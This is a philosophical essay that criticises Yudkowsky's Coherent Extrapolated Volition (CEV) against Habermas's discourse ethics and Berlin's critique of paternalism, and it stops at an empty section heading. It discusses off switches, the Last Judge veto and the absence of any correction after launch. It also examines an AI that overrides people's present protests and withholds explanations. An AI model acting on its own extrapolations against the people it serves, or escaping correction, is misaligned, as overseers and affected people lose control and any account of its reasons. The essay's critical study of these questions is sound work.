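Advocates can also treat their conclusion as provisional. Habermas says that anyone who asserts something as true is obliged to defend it against all future objections, and he regards the rightness of norms as analogous to truth. The bakers may therefore speak for a colleague who is on sick leave, as long as she can reopen the question when she returns. This is probably his strongest reply, because a prediction that nobody may challenge is not provisional in this way. The reply doesn't help when the decision is irreversible. For example,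 people who find nuclear waste under their town in five hundred years can object, but they will have to live with the waste and the people who buried it won't be there to answer them.

As with Apel's mafia groups, it is not enough for everyone present to agree. The bakers might vote unanimously to load the vans under their neighbours' windows at three in the morning. So even a well-attended meeting needs a representative for the people outside it, such as a neighbour's friend, an ombudsman or a language model.

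Some people cannot take part. Alexy's first rule admits anyone able to speak and act, while (U) covers everyone affected, so infants and people with advanced dementia count even though they cannot join in. Others must decide how to feed a baby without his consent. Because he cannot give or refuse it, the case for participation offers little guidance, and predicting his interests more accurately would be a clear improvement.

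But there may be no single answer to predict. What the baby will say at thirty about how his parents raised him depends partly on how they raise him. If they bring him up to approve of their customs, his later approval is weak evidence for those customs. He can at least object once he has grown up. A woman with dementia may have told her family what she wanted while she still could. Future generations can neither object nor say what they want before people make decisions that affect them, and those decisions may also shape what they come to value.

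Yudkowsky would include infants in CEV, though extrapolating a mind that has not yet formed a wish to grow up raises its own problems. He would leave future people out of the starting calculation. He cares about them a great deal, but he thinks that at least some of the key decisions rightly belong to people now alive, and that later generations should be able to rethink those decisions.

In practice, the living would speak for future people under either theory. Advocates who ignored future generations would be misapplying (U), which requires them to consider everyone affected. But CEV would be working as designed if it ignored future generations because people's extrapolated wishes showed no concern for them.

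### When the conversation is only a model

CEV models what people would want if they "had grown up farther together," including how they would influence one another by arguing about morality. Yudkowsky concedes that social interaction is probably too complex to predict in the real world, but he says the same of individual volition.

Modelling these exchanges makes CEV less monological than some theories Habermas criticizes. In Rawls's original position, imaginary contractors choose principles of justice without knowing who they are. McCarthy notes that one person could carry out this procedure alone. CEV keeps the differences between people, so it could model Irena telling Tomas about her father and Tomas changing his view as a result. The content of the reasoning is dialogical, although a single machine does all of it.

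If the modelling were perfect, CEV could resolve Habermas's worry about distorted interests. It could also model the criticism that leads people to describe their needs differently. But the people themselves would not hear that criticism, and Yudkowsky would not want the AI to tell them, because he guesses that it would hurt humanity if a CEV argued with people or even displayed its reasoning. He thinks people should invent their own philosophies. If they came to rely on their extrapolated volitions for answers, they might eventually lose every other way of finding them.

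Habermas could share this fear of dependence, but he would conclude from it that the AI should explain its decisions. People who never hear the reasons for a decision cannot learn from them or find the mistakes in them. The silence Yudkowsky proposes would keep people from treating the AI as an oracle, but they would have to live with decisions it never explained.

It is also unclear who would be making those decisions. Samantha Atkins objected to Yudkowsky that even a benevolent AI would be a solution from outside humanity. He answered that she could assign moral responsibility for the repair to the programmers and donors. They are human and meant to fix things, so he would call it a case of humanity solving its own problems "on a highly abstract level". He admits that for a specific choice within CEV, there may be no individual who ever intended to make it. By Habermas's standard, this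 is too abstract. If a machine writes a new rota for forty bakers, the bakers have not written it themselves merely because a human built the machine.

Yudkowsky says that a coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) has no moral authority, and that he would have no obligation to change his opinions to match it. He would enjoy knowing that his own choices had played a role in the extrapolation, because it would give him a sense of participation. But he guesses that CEV could work without that feeling, and he compares its task to emergency first aid.

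The comparison answers part of the objection. Paramedics rightly treat an unconscious man without holding a discussion first, but they do not then rewrite the rules of his household. CEV's first task includes choosing what will succeed it, which might be a constitution for everybody. The case for letting people take part is much stronger in that choice than in stopping an immediate disaster.

### The switch to direct voting

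Yudkowsky expects people to take over from the extrapolation eventually. A person's present decision already counts for something in it, but the horror of a wiser future self at that decision may outweigh it. As people learn more and become wiser, their decisions should come closer to their volitions, and their direct votes could then determine the outcome. He thinks this follows from CEV's purpose and needs no extra rule, since the only problem with direct voting is that people now vote for things they would not want on reflection.

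Under this condition, people get to vote only when their votes would produce roughly what the AI would have done anyway. If a vote were only a way to find out what people want, it would add almost nothing by then. Yudkowsky may favour a vote partly because it is simpler than extrapolating everyone's mind. But he lists the switch to a vote under the aim of keeping humankind "ultimately in charge of its own destiny", which suggests that he too thinks it matters who decides, apart from whether they decide well.

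Habermas would still find a vote insufficient, because people can vote without giving one another reasons. People might also need practice at governing themselves. Yudkowsky says he has to make his own decisions so that he can someday "grow up and vote". If people learn partly by governing themselves badly, making them wait until they are ready may delay their readiness.

### Having a say and being heard

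Habermas's case for real discussion assumes that people who take part can affect the result. The political theorists Iris Marion Young, in *Communication and the Other* (1996), and Lynn Sanders, in *Against Deliberation* (1997), argue that an equal right to speak does not ensure this. Young points out that discussions tend to reward people who are assertive, dispassionate and used to speaking formally. These traits are more common among people with education and status. Sanders cites research on American juries, where some jurors talk and persuade more than others for reasons that have little to do with their arguments.

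At the bakery, Irena may speak for as long as she likes. If her Polish accent and hesitations make her colleagues take her less seriously, she has exercised every right on Alexy's list and still had little influence. Habermas can say that this discussion falls short of his ideal because something other than the better argument has moved people. He is right, but the participants, who sincerely believe that Tomas made the better case, may have no way of noticing.

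Young and Sanders would widen what counts as a contribution. Young recommends greeting, rhetoric and storytelling alongside argument. Sanders recommends testimony, in which people tell others about their own experience without having to argue for a proposal. Habermas already gives everyone the right to express attitudes, desires and needs, so he has no reason to exclude Irena's account of her nights. But people may still not give it proper weight.

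CEV would take Irena's wishes from a model of her mind, so she would not need to be eloquent. That may seem to give it an advantage here, but the AI also has to model how people influence one another. If it models the bakers as they are, the simulated Irena will lose the argument for the same bad reasons that the real Irena does. If it corrects their prejudice, its designers need some way to decide how persuasive she should have been.

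## Who performs the idealization, and who can check it?

When CEV's designers decide how persuasive Irena should have been, they choose a standard of improvement. Other people or a machine may then apply that standard, and someone needs to be able to correct the result. In CEV, the programmers choose the initial dynamic, which defines the improvements. The AI then applies it to everybody, but it is less clear who could correct the AI.

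Ideal-advisor accounts define a person's good but don't say who should work out what it is. Brandt's professor can review the facts about Los Angeles himself and decide when to stop. Nobody can become Railton's all-knowing A+, so anyone who reports what A+ wants is guessing. If Rosati is right to doubt that even a real advisor's wishes would have authority over the professor, then his dean's guess at those wishes has even less authority.

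### Advice for one's enemies

Yudkowsky calls AI programmers "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no larger vote than anyone else. He expects the objection that people disagree about what is fair. Dennis, for instance, may think it fair for him to own the world. Yudkowsky answers that he will delete your name from any advice you give him before he reads it. You then can't tell him to give you the world, and you wouldn't want him to give it to Dennis, so the best general advice you can still give is to ignore all such claims.

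He develops the idea with a thought experiment about al-Qaeda programmers who are skilled enough to build a safe superintelligence. They still want to destroy Israel and the United States and to subordinate women to men. But they also fear that they are making moral mistakes they cannot see. To protect themselves, they ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jew who was writing such an AI, and they resolve to follow it too. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

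1. One of them proposes telling him to implement the Qur'an. The others reply that an atheist would never take this advice, and that he might misread the book if he did.
2. They look instead for advice that could rescue anyone from deep errors. They could persuade him to accept it by pointing out that he would want them to follow it as well.
3. They tell him not to trust his present self, but to extrapolate a version of himself who knows more and has grown up farther together with humanity.
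4. They tell him to include the whole world, since he would not agree to include only Muslims.
5. Because only about a quarter of the world is Muslim, they ask him to extrapolate far enough for everyone else to see the light of Islam, as they expect people to do.

Yudkowsky casts himself as the atheist and takes the advice. The exercise stops a programmer from treating his own values as a special case. A programmer who wants to write women's equality into the AI has to ask whether he would want al-Qaeda's programmers to write in the opposite.

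But the two sides agree partly because they expect different results. The terrorists think that extrapolation will lead to Islam, and Yudkowsky does not. Fred and Ana likewise agreed while neither knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky seems aware of this. He says he would rather the terrorists kept imagining Islam triumphant than discovered that everyone would end up an atheist and felt tempted to meddle. He also makes up what both sides say, and real members of al-Qaeda might refuse to go beyond the Qur'an. He admits he doesn't know whether even cautious AI projects would have nothing left to fight over.

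The exercise also does not remove the programmers' influence. Yudkowsky writes, "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." He accepts that their choices may make a huge difference to the future, but adds that a bird chirping outside their window might do the same. He proposes rolling thirteen dice to choose the random numbers that start the program. Dice are a fair way to pick a number when nobody has reason to prefer one over another, but the programmers will have reasons for preferring one definition of "knew more" to another, and other people may want to hear those reasons.

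### Wiser by whose judgement?

Samantha Atkins suggested to Yudkowsky that the best volition might belong to a few individuals, and that most people might come to share it once they were wise enough. He replied that "wise enough" was exactly what he was trying to describe. An AI can find a standard of wisdom only in people's own judgements about it.

Yudkowsky dislikes giving wiser and kinder people more weight. If the programmers wrote in their own test of wisdom, they would be "taking over the world by proxy", and he doesn't think it wise to rely on people who judge themselves wiser than others. Even the best people alive might not be good enough, in which case the AI would have to extrapolate them too. He asks why it should not then extrapolate everyone.

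The AI therefore has to start from what people now call wisdom and revise the definition in rounds. Small differences at the start could matter a great deal. Suppose that Fred's people admire both respect for elders and willingness to question them, and that each person's balance between the two is scored from 0 to 100, with 50 as an equal mixture. If each round doubles a person's distance from 50, someone who starts at 51 moves to 52, 54, 58, 66, 82 and then 100, where the scale ends. Someone who starts at 49 falls to 0 in the same six rounds.

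Both sequences settle, and the extrapolated person at the end of each approves of the idea of wisdom that led there. So an answer that has stopped changing isn't necessarily right. Real extrapolation might behave differently, and a rule that halved the distance each time would bring both people towards 50. But the programmers couldn't say that the starting definition made no difference until they knew which kind of rule they had written.

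Yudkowsky recognizes that different starting definitions may lead to different attractors, end points that are each best by their own standard. The AI might survey these and predict what humane philosophers would think of them, though it would need some definition of improvement to extrapolate the philosophers. If several end points remained, he would accept any that gave humanity a Nice Place to Live. That seems reasonable if people today would find all of them tolerable, but it is harder to accept if only people already changed by all the rounds would.

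### An off switch but no steering wheel

The Last Judge is a possible safeguard in case the programmers choose badly. They would pick someone tolerant and broad-minded, who would look at the AI's forecast and could return only a 1 to go ahead or a 0 to stop. Yudkowsky is not sure the plan needs a Last Judge and thinks one would be hard to set up safely.

The Judge would have to tell a moral disaster from a moral improvement that looks like a disaster. Yudkowsky imagines Americans in 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended, but most would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether abolition had been a mistake. He thinks even a very good future is certain to contain something that horrifies us. The Judge would therefore block real progress if he vetoed whatever horrified him, but he might approve a catastrophe if he learned to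 ignore his horror.

Yudkowsky gives a harder case. Infants do not yet want to become adult humans, so an AI that followed each infant's volition might turn them into something else. A Last Judge might see the bereft parents weeping, read wise-sounding philosophical arguments for leaving the infants alone, and have to decide whether to shut down the AI. Yudkowsky does not expect this to happen, but he says that if he wrote down ten such questions, he would not get them all right.

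The Judge also sees only what the AI predicts. He may catch a bad outcome that the AI foresees and approves of, but if the AI has misunderstood people and wrongly predicts that they will be happy, he will see no reason to object.

Yudkowsky's rule for the programmers is "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." Before the final launch they may destroy the AI, vote among themselves on whether to do so, or leave the choice to a Last Judge, but they may not adjust a running CEV to get a result they prefer. He says refusing to launch leaves humanity no worse off. But he fears that careless researchers will build a lethal AI first, and a team that shares this fear will find it hard to refuse.

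The programmers can also steer the outcome by repeatedly refusing results. If the first attempt fails, Yudkowsky would let them try something else, such as extrapolating an idealized generic human with a push towards altruism, or an imaginary civilization of unusually nice people. He allows about three tries, which he equates with 1.6 bits of influence, since choosing among three options takes log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits. Sixteen tries would give the programmers four bits, and he thinks they should be extremely reluctant to go that far. But this measure counts only the number of options, and 1.6 bits is a great deal of power if the three futures are very different.

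Christian Rovner worried about what CEV might do to minorities. Yudkowsky had written that 80% of extrapolated humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%, and he confirmed that nothing in the design ruled this out. He refused to add a bill of rights because he thinks programmers who write one are taking over the world, a point he illustrates with hypothetical al-Qaeda programmers. He offered only the Last Judge as a safeguard. "Either humanity has the power of determination, or the programmers do," he told Rovner. But by "humanity" he means the AI's extrapolation of humanity. He doesn't consider that living people could discuss and adopt a bill of rights before the programmers began.

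Yudkowsky later favoured adding another veto, held by the extrapolated volition of his institute's donors, perhaps weighted by the share of income each had given. That volition could use the veto once and would have no other control. He saw that he would also have to keep the main extrapolation from aiming for a result that would only just escape the veto.

This proposal is hard to reconcile with giving nobody a larger vote, although he can reply that the donors could only stop the AI, not direct it. The veto may also be a weak check. A living Last Judge would make up his own mind, but the AI would have to predict the donors' verdict with the same kind of model it uses for everyone else, so one flaw in the modelling could distort both the plan and the veto.

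### The theorist at the drafting table

In discourse ethics, the participants apply the standard to one another. A dying patient, for example, can object without anyone's permission that the hospital's threats have made the nurses' agreement worthless. Habermas accuses some philosophers of taking this work away from citizens. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he rebuked Rawls for working out a good society's norms in advance, "on the drafting table", and using them to judge existing society.

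Habermas (1998) objects in *The Inclusion of the Other* that real citizens live under institutions built on principles Rawls's imaginary contractors have already agreed on. He argues that all the essential discussions have by then taken place within the theory, so citizens can help keep their constitution stable but cannot treat it as an unfinished project that each generation takes up again. Habermas grants that Rawls did not intend this. Rawls held that students of philosophy help to formulate such ideas only as citizens among others.

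Habermas would limit philosophy to clarifying the moral point of view and the procedure of democratic legitimation. He argues that only a complete design for society creates a danger of political paternalism, since a theory of procedure does not decide in advance what citizens will conclude. Yudkowsky could defend himself similarly, because he too offers only a way of finding a constitution for humanity instead of writing one. But citizens can carry out Habermas's procedure themselves and object to how it is going, whereas only the AI can carry out Yudkowsky's.

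Still, Habermas also relies on rules that theorists drafted, since no assembly voted for (U) or for Alexy's rules. He calls his method rational reconstruction and modelled it partly on Noam Chomsky's linguistics. A native speaker can reject an ungrammatical sentence without being able to state the rule it breaks, and a linguist works out the rule from many such reactions. Habermas similarly tries to state the rules that people already follow when they argue. If he succeeds, he has described their standard rather than imposed his own. He accepts that his account might be false.

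It is less clear what would prove Habermas wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that Jørgen Pedersen finds it uncertain what counts as success or failure for a theory like his. Apel asks what it would mean to falsify presuppositions that nobody can avoid. A linguist has reason to revise a grammar when competent speakers keep using a sentence it forbids, but when a committee keeps ignoring its junior members, Habermas can say that the committee is violating its own presuppositions. He needs some way to distinguish a rule people break from one they never accepted.

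He also concedes that his procedure is not normatively neutral, because it involves a particular idea of autonomy as choice guided by reason. In his political theory he goes further and derives five kinds of basic rights, including rights to equal liberties, to political participation and to adequate living conditions. He describes the more basic of these as placeholders that citizens must fill in for themselves, but he has still decided a fair amount before they begin.

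### Who calls the meeting?

Imagine that the bakery owner gives up her prediction machine and invites all forty employees to discuss night work at noon on Tuesday. Her choice of time and agenda influences the result without silencing anyone. Irena finished her shift at six and is asleep. The agenda asks how to share the nights, so nobody considers whether the bakery could do some of its baking in the evening. Alexy's rules allow anyone present to raise the question, but the bakers may not know that the ovens are free in the evening, or may not want to use up their colleagues' lunch hour.

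Like CEV's programmers, she has chosen the starting point, but she lacks their monopoly on it because other people can call meetings too. In his early work on the public sphere, Habermas described the coffee houses and salons where private citizens discussed affairs of state as if social rank did not matter, although nearly all of them were educated men with property. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, the philosopher Nancy Fraser drew attention to "subaltern counterpublics", in which subordinated groups hold their own discussions. Habermas came to agree that a society can contain many overlapping publics. The night bakers could meet at dawn and draw up their own agenda, but they would still have to get the owner to consider it, and the right to hold a meeting gives them little power to do that.

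### A European account of progress

In *The End of Progress* (2016), the philosopher Amy Allen objects to the view of history behind Habermas's standard. Building on work by Enrique Dussel and Gurminder Bhambra, she argues that he treats modernization as a learning process, which commits him to what she calls a "progressive view of history", in which European modernity is the more advanced stage. On this view, people with other traditions may appear to disagree with Europeans only because they have not yet learned what Europeans know.

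The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *The End of Progress* presents Allen's argument as a trilemma. Social critics can fall into relativism, try to ground their norms in reason alone, or defend those norms as the outcome of progress that has already happened. Allen thinks Habermas avoids the first two only by relying on progress. *Looking Forward to Progress* (2018), which also discusses the book, describes progress as having a "load-bearing role" in his account. The failed derivation of (U) makes this reliance a more serious problem. If (U) followed from the rules of argument, Habermas could defend it without appealing to history. Without that derivation, he needs some other reason to think that (U) is more than one society's way of settling disputes.

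According to a review of Allen's book in the LSE Review of Books (2017), Habermas openly traces the ideals of human rights, democracy, freedom and equality to Europe's Judeo-Christian heritage, but insists that they have universal scope. Jay (2018), in *Martin Jay reviews The End of Progress*, connects the dispute with the old question of whether ideas can transcend their origins. Some plainly can, as decimal numerals came from India and nobody thinks that this makes European arithmetic doubtful.

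But if Habermas supports (U) by saying that people learned their way to it, he has to distinguish learning from other kinds of change, including those that followed conquest. He grants that identifying a learning process requires a prior standpoint of evaluation. He says that philosophers find this standpoint in philosophy's own aim of impartiality, and that the social movements that criticize modern societies from within confirm it. Habermas thus uses a modern idea of impartiality to decide which changes were learning, and then uses the history of learning to support that idea. This circularity is much like Yudkowsky's difficulty with "wiser".

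Yudkowsky is open to the same charge. He writes that humanity's moral ideas have improved greatly over the last few thousand years, and he wants CEV to extrapolate this improvement. Allen could ask him who judged that these ideas had improved.

Defenders of Habermas can reply that his rules are themselves open to dispute, because they allow anyone to question any assertion, including his. In a community where young people do not contradict their elders in public, members might object to the rule that everyone should question everyone else directly, and propose that young people speak through an older relative. If others found that young people spoke more frankly this way, they could revise the rule, and Habermas would have learned from people outside Europe.

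To get that far, however, the critics have to question assertions and give reasons, as the existing rules require. If they refuse, they may never be heard, and if they argue that argument is the wrong way to settle such matters, Habermas can accuse them of performative contradiction. So the reply works well for people who want to amend a rule, but much less well for those who reject argument as a way of settling disputes.

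Allen also needs a standard, and in *Progress, Normativity, and the "Decolonization" of Critical Theory* (2019) she tells her critics that she draws hers from Theodor Adorno and Michel Foucault and considers it consonant with postcolonial theory. Both men were European, and Sager (2017), reviewing her earlier book for the LSE Review of Books, questions whether it escapes the Eurocentrism it opposes. Even if it does not, her criticism of Habermas would still stand.

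### Noticing a mistake and undoing it

Suppose the bakers hold a good discussion and agree to change shifts every week, but all of them underestimate how badly this will affect their sleep. Within a month they are exhausted. They can tell that something is wrong without finding the flaw in their original reasoning, and any of them can ask to reopen the question. If they agree on a new rota, they can start using it the following week.

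People do not always notice so quickly. The women taught by their society that nature fixes the relations between the sexes might live under unfair customs for generations without objecting. Those who benefit can also refuse to reopen a discussion, and some victims can never object, however open the discussion is.

An accurate CEV would do better in such cases. Yudkowsky wants it to discover which ordinary practices people will one day regard as crimes, as they came to regard slavery. His possible examples include keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school. People would not have to regret a practice before the rules changed, because "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now." Chimpanzees could benefit even though they cannot take part in a discussion.

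Suppose the AI makes the bakers' mistake on a larger scale, because all its models understate how much people suffer from irregular sleep. A Last Judge sees nothing wrong in the forecast and approves it. When people later complain, the AI has to decide whether its models were wrong or whether the complaints are a passing reaction that wiser people would disregard. A well-designed AI should treat unexpected complaints as evidence against its models. But CEV also allows the predicted judgement of a future self to outweigh a present protest, and the AI would use the suspect models to make that prediction.

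A critic told Yudkowsky that CEV looked like something its makers would perfect and then impose, when it should take feedback from the people it was meant to help. He answered that feedback is only a form of information, and that the AI could obtain or predict most of it in advance. That may be true of an AI with good models, but when its models are bad, the most useful feedback is whatever it failed to predict. Yudkowsky did concede that people would not want the AI to do some things until they had actually decided on them, even if it could predict their decision.

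Undoing a mistake would be harder still. After the final launch the programmers have no special role, and the 2004 design gives nobody else an off switch, so any correction has to come from the extrapolation itself or from whatever replaces it. When Philip Sutton asked what happens if someone disagrees with the CEV, Yudkowsky called it silly and even harmful to argue with one's own extrapolated volition. Yet he also said he might disagree with his own because he had missed some considerations, because he was ornery, or because the extrapolation was wrong. If the AI does not explain itself, he has no good way to tell which. A baker who objects to the rota may be mistaken too, but she can ask her colleagues why they think so.

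## When does acting on idealized wishes become paternalism?

Suppose a man objects to something the AI has done, and its defenders tell him he has no complaint because the AI is only doing what he really wants. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin attacked this kind of answer in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), when it came from rulers who claimed to speak for a class, a nation or a church.

### Berlin and the "real" self

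Berlin starts from the harmless wish to be one's own master. A man with this wish may notice that he is sometimes a slave to his passions. He then thinks of himself as two selves, a rational one that ought to rule and an unruly one that ought to obey. Once he has divided himself like this, somebody else can claim to speak for the rational half, and can go on to claim more and more:

1. I know better than you do what is good for you.
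2. You would not resist me if you were rational and as wise as I am.
3. Your "real" self already wills what I am making you do, so I am not coercing you.

Berlin allows that the first two claims may be true, and that coercing people for the sake of justice or public health is sometimes justified. He calls the last one a "monstrous impersonation" because it equates what a person would choose if he were different with what he actually chooses. An official who keeps a feverish man indoors for his own good restricts his freedom and owes him a justification. If she says that his real self wants to stay in, then by her account she owes him none, and his protests only show how much he needs her help. Berlin said that "curtailing freedom isn't the same as freedom" in a 1962 interview reproduced in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, the Isaiah Berlin Virtual Library's online guide to the lecture.

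This argument does not apply to ideal-advisor accounts as such. Railton's claim that clear liquids are good for Lonnie is only about Lonnie's good, and someone who believes it can still give Lonnie the milk he asked for. To justify taking the milk away, she would need a further principle about when people may interfere with one another. The accounts do make the impersonation easier, because the advisor is a version of Lonnie himself. "Lonnie-Plus wants Lonnie to want clear liquids" is easily shortened to "Lonnie really wants clear liquids," though Railton's account does not depend on the second claim.

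CEV is more open to the charge of paternalism, since Yudkowsky wants an AI to act on the result. He also sometimes says what people want instead of what they would want. This is harmless when he says that Fred wants box B, because Fred would agree at once, but less so when he says that under CEV humanity at no point hands its destiny to "an external god". In CEV a machine acts on its predictions of what altered people would want. Calling this humanity's self-determination amounts to claiming that the people the machine overrules have already chosen. Berlin had noticed that the real self can be expanded in this way until it is a whole society, whose single will overrides its members for the sake of their own higher freedom.

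Yudkowsky does not fully agree with Berlin's tyrants, though. He denies that CEV has any moral authority, so someone it overrules may still think it wrong. He could also drop the talk of self-determination and say openly that the AI will sometimes coerce people because the alternative is worse. He comes close to saying this when he remarks that even an external god would be better than being dead. If he did say it, he would have to justify the coercion, as Berlin thinks anyone should.

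How much CEV would coerce people is a separate question. Berlin distinguishes who governs a person from how far anyone interferes with them, and points out that a liberal-minded despot could leave his subjects a good deal of liberty. If CEV changed only a few background rules, people might have more freedom to live as they liked than most governments now give them, and still have no share in governing.

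### The friend and the genie

Yudkowsky addresses this danger in a short section on the "obvious moral hazard" of his idea. In everyday life, he says, a helpful person should not extrapolate a friend's volition past the point where the friend would readily agree, because people predict one another too unreliably and have evolved too strong a tendency to meddle in other people's lives "for their own good". If the friend says he has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept that. Likewise, he argues, nobody should believe a politician who claims to be following a person's volition while that person protests. The only exceptions he mentions are ones that society already recognizes, such as between parents and children.

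He then imagines giving Fred a genie. Fred makes a dangerous wish, and the genie tries to explain the danger. Fred indignantly orders it to stop answering back, so it grants the wish. Yudkowsky does not think giving Fred this genie helped him, and sees little moral difference between killing Fred with a genie and killing him with a bullet. If the genie had been a friend, Fred's reply would have settled the matter, but Yudkowsky writes that genies are not human and "different precautions apply."

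The example is persuasive, but it supports less than CEV needs. A friend who gives way to Fred only stands back while Fred takes his own risk, whereas the genie carries out the act that kills him. A pharmacist can refuse to sell a man poison without claiming any authority over the rest of his life, and the genie could likewise refuse the wish and do nothing more. It doesn't follow that the genie may grant Fred a wish he never made, or rearrange his village while he protests. An AI that acts on extrapolated wishes would need permission to do such things.

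Yudkowsky gives no explicit argument for the exemption at this point in the essay, but a reader can construct one from his two reasons for restraining human friends. If an AI predicted people accurately and had no urge to meddle, neither reason would apply to it.

Yudkowsky's later essay *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* supports the part about meddling, although it does not mention CEV. He argues that humans run on "corrupted hardware", because evolution has shaped them to sincerely believe they are seizing power for everyone's benefit and then use it for their own. The feeling that seizing power is righteous is therefore poor evidence that it would do any good, and he thinks people should follow a flat rule against it. But he thinks this tendency is a specific biological adaptation that would not appear spontaneously in the code of a well-designed AI. He would not be alarmed if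 such an AI judged it right to push one person in front of a train to save five, although he would not do it himself.

Even if he is right about evolution, an AI's makers could accidentally give it other faults. The makers are also human, so if launching an AI that will overrule people seems righteous to them, they have the same reason to distrust that feeling as any other revolutionary. Yudkowsky accepts something like this in 2004, when he says that it takes courage not to take over the world when doing so seems like a good idea. He advises programmers never to act without giving "some humane higher intelligence a veto", but in this case they would have built that intelligence themselves.

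The claim about accurate prediction is conditional. Yudkowsky says he will not trust any design until he sees that it works, and then only as far as he sees it work. Fred can test a friend's guess about box B by opening the box. A forecast of what Fred would want after fifty more years of growing up is much harder to test, particularly if the AI acts on it and Fred never has those fifty years.

Both reasons also concern the helper's defects. But Fred's "I still disagree" may settle the matter because it is his life, not because his friends are bad at predicting him. In that case, even a perfect friend or a perfect machine would have to respect it. The example of the bakery owner with her infallible forecast raised the same problem. Yudkowsky shows how an AI might escape some reasons for human restraint but leaves out the one Fred would probably give, so the case for exempting the AI is at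 best half made.

### Infants, minorities and rights

Some paternalism is unavoidable, because infants cannot make the decisions their lives depend on. Yudkowsky worries that the volitions of infants, and of people with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease, might not include what everyone else would call a rescue.

He therefore lets other people's extrapolated wishes count. He asks readers who fear a "tyranny of the extrapolated majority" whether they are sure they don't want a tyranny of the 95% here. He leaves open what the majority would decide. A later civilization might let infants develop into whatever they liked, or require every six-year-old to grow into an eighteen-year-old before choosing what to become next. If the programmers gave each individual a separate wish from the start, they would be deciding this question in advance.

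This position is reasonable for infants. Parents have always acted on wishes that their children don't yet have, and no infant has made a decision that the AI would be overriding. But Yudkowsky gives the majority the same power over adults who have made decisions, which troubled Christian Rovner. Yudkowsky asked him whether he wanted a small minority's idea of an inalienable right to have power over him. Rovner answered that it should have power only over the minority themselves, and that his libertarianism was about *not* imposing one's will on others. Yudkowsky told him to go one step further and not impose libertarianism on humankind.

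The reply equates two different restrictions. A rule that stops 80% of people from disenfranchising the other 20% takes one option away from the majority, while disenfranchisement would take away nearly every option the minority has. Programmers would be making a choice for humanity whether they wrote in the rule or left it out.

Yudkowsky grants that if libertarianism is correct, he is wrong to design a starting procedure that allows coercion. He guesses that the procedure's successor will contain a bill of rights, perhaps one that binds people forever even if they change their minds. He also predicts that the majority will later say of each right in it that the programmers should never have made it subject to a vote. He still won't write a bill of rights, because he expects that he would get some of the rights wrong. That is a good reason not to write a long list, but a weaker reason for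 having no list at all, since he expects people to wish there had been one.

Some of what CEV might do or allow would be oppression rather than paternalism, because it would not be for the victims' own good. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a selfish majority might let anyone with enough computing power create innocent beings and torture them, because the majority would lose nothing by it. Paternalism and oppression call for different defences, but someone whom CEV overruled might not know which he was suffering. The AI combines everybody's wishes before it acts, and Yudkowsky does not want it to tell him whether it overruled him for his own sake or for other people's.

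### An AI that does not explain itself

To keep people from depending on the AI for answers, Yudkowsky wants "a real CEV that will shut up and help." He also thinks a person who argues with his own extrapolated volition talks himself out of "a good answer", but the person is arguing because he doubts that the answer is good.

In discourse, this kind of silence breaks the rule that speakers must justify an assertion on request or explain why they won't. If the dying patient asks why her doctor hid the diagnosis, he might be allowed to withhold the answer to protect someone else's confidence. But he has to tell her that this is his reason, and she may ask whether it is true. An AI could answer the first request for an explanation with a standing notice that explanations make people dependent. If someone then asked how anybody knew this and got no reply, the AI would be breaking the rule.

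A defender of CEV could answer that the duty applies only to those who make claims. An AI without moral authority asserts nothing about what is right. Yudkowsky imagines its rules as apparent behaviours of nature, and we do not ask nature for reasons. But the AI's rules, unlike nature's, would have reasons behind them. Yudkowsky wants people to be able to understand and predict the rules, but they would learn only what happens, not why. If the AI abolished ageing, a man who had looked forward to growing old would lose that chance because of a judgement about what people want, and he could not find out what the judgement was.

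The silence also undermines the rule for friends. Fred could settle the matter by saying that he had heard the argument and still disagreed, but he can't say that if nobody puts the argument to him.

### Warnings, exits and later approval

Yudkowsky originally gave warnings priority over positive steering. This offers some protection, since a ban on one act leaves all the others open, but it would not help a mountaineer much if the banned act were climbing. The mountaineer also might not understand the ban, because Yudkowsky would accept warnings from more distant idealized selves than he would accept instructions from. Yudkowsky later withdrew this priority as a fixed part of the design.

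Yudkowsky has a better defence against the charge that CEV would overprotect people. He mentions *With Folded Hands*, a science-fiction story in which robots protect human life and prevent distress but care nothing for liberty. Programmers could build such robots if they specified safety as a goal and forgot to include freedom. CEV would take account of people's wish for freedom along with everything else they value, so the mountaineer's love of risk would count as a reason to let him climb.

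It would count as only one wish among many, though. The AI would weigh the mountaineer's freedom against his safety and other people's peace of mind, and could find that these outweigh it. He may instead think of his freedom as a limit on what others are allowed to do for his benefit, however large the benefit. An AI could respect that view if enough extrapolated people shared it, but then the limit would be something they had granted him and could have refused.

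The escape clause has a similar weakness, because the AI replaces itself or shuts down when people's extrapolated volitions reject it. In Berlin's terms, this gives the power to reject the AI to the real self rather than to the actual person who is protesting. Yudkowsky also writes that "if we scream, the rules change", which suggests that actual protest would have some effect. But he doesn't say how much protest it would take, or what happens if the AI predicts that the protesters will soon be glad.

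Later approval seems at first to be a stronger defence. Parents who make a child learn to swim hope that she will thank them, and when she does, most people think the parents were right. Similarly, Fred's predictable regret over box A is a reason to give him box B, because he would have no such regret about box B.

In other cases, people would approve of whichever outcome they got. Yudkowsky thinks a selfish 80% might vote for a rule ensuring that the kinder 20% also grow up selfish. If the rule passes, the 20% will be content with it because they will no longer care about what they have lost. If it fails, they will be glad to have stayed kind. Their approval therefore gives no reason to prefer either outcome, and anyone who cited only their contentment after the rule passed would be justifying the rule by an effect it produced.

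Comparing the two outcomes helps, but we also want to know how the approval came about. Suppose a drug makes everyone who takes it placid and grateful, while people who never take it have the usual regrets. The comparison favours the drug, but hardly anyone would think a doctor was therefore entitled to put it in the water supply. The swimmer can describe what she gained in terms she would have understood before her first lesson, such as going out in a boat with her friends, whereas the patient may be able to say only that he feels grateful.

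The same problem arises if extrapolation has several possible end points. If people would approve of whichever end point they reached, their approval cannot show that it is a good one. Someone who has not reached any of them has to judge that, and the only such people are those living now, who have not yet approved.

### Limits that no wish may override

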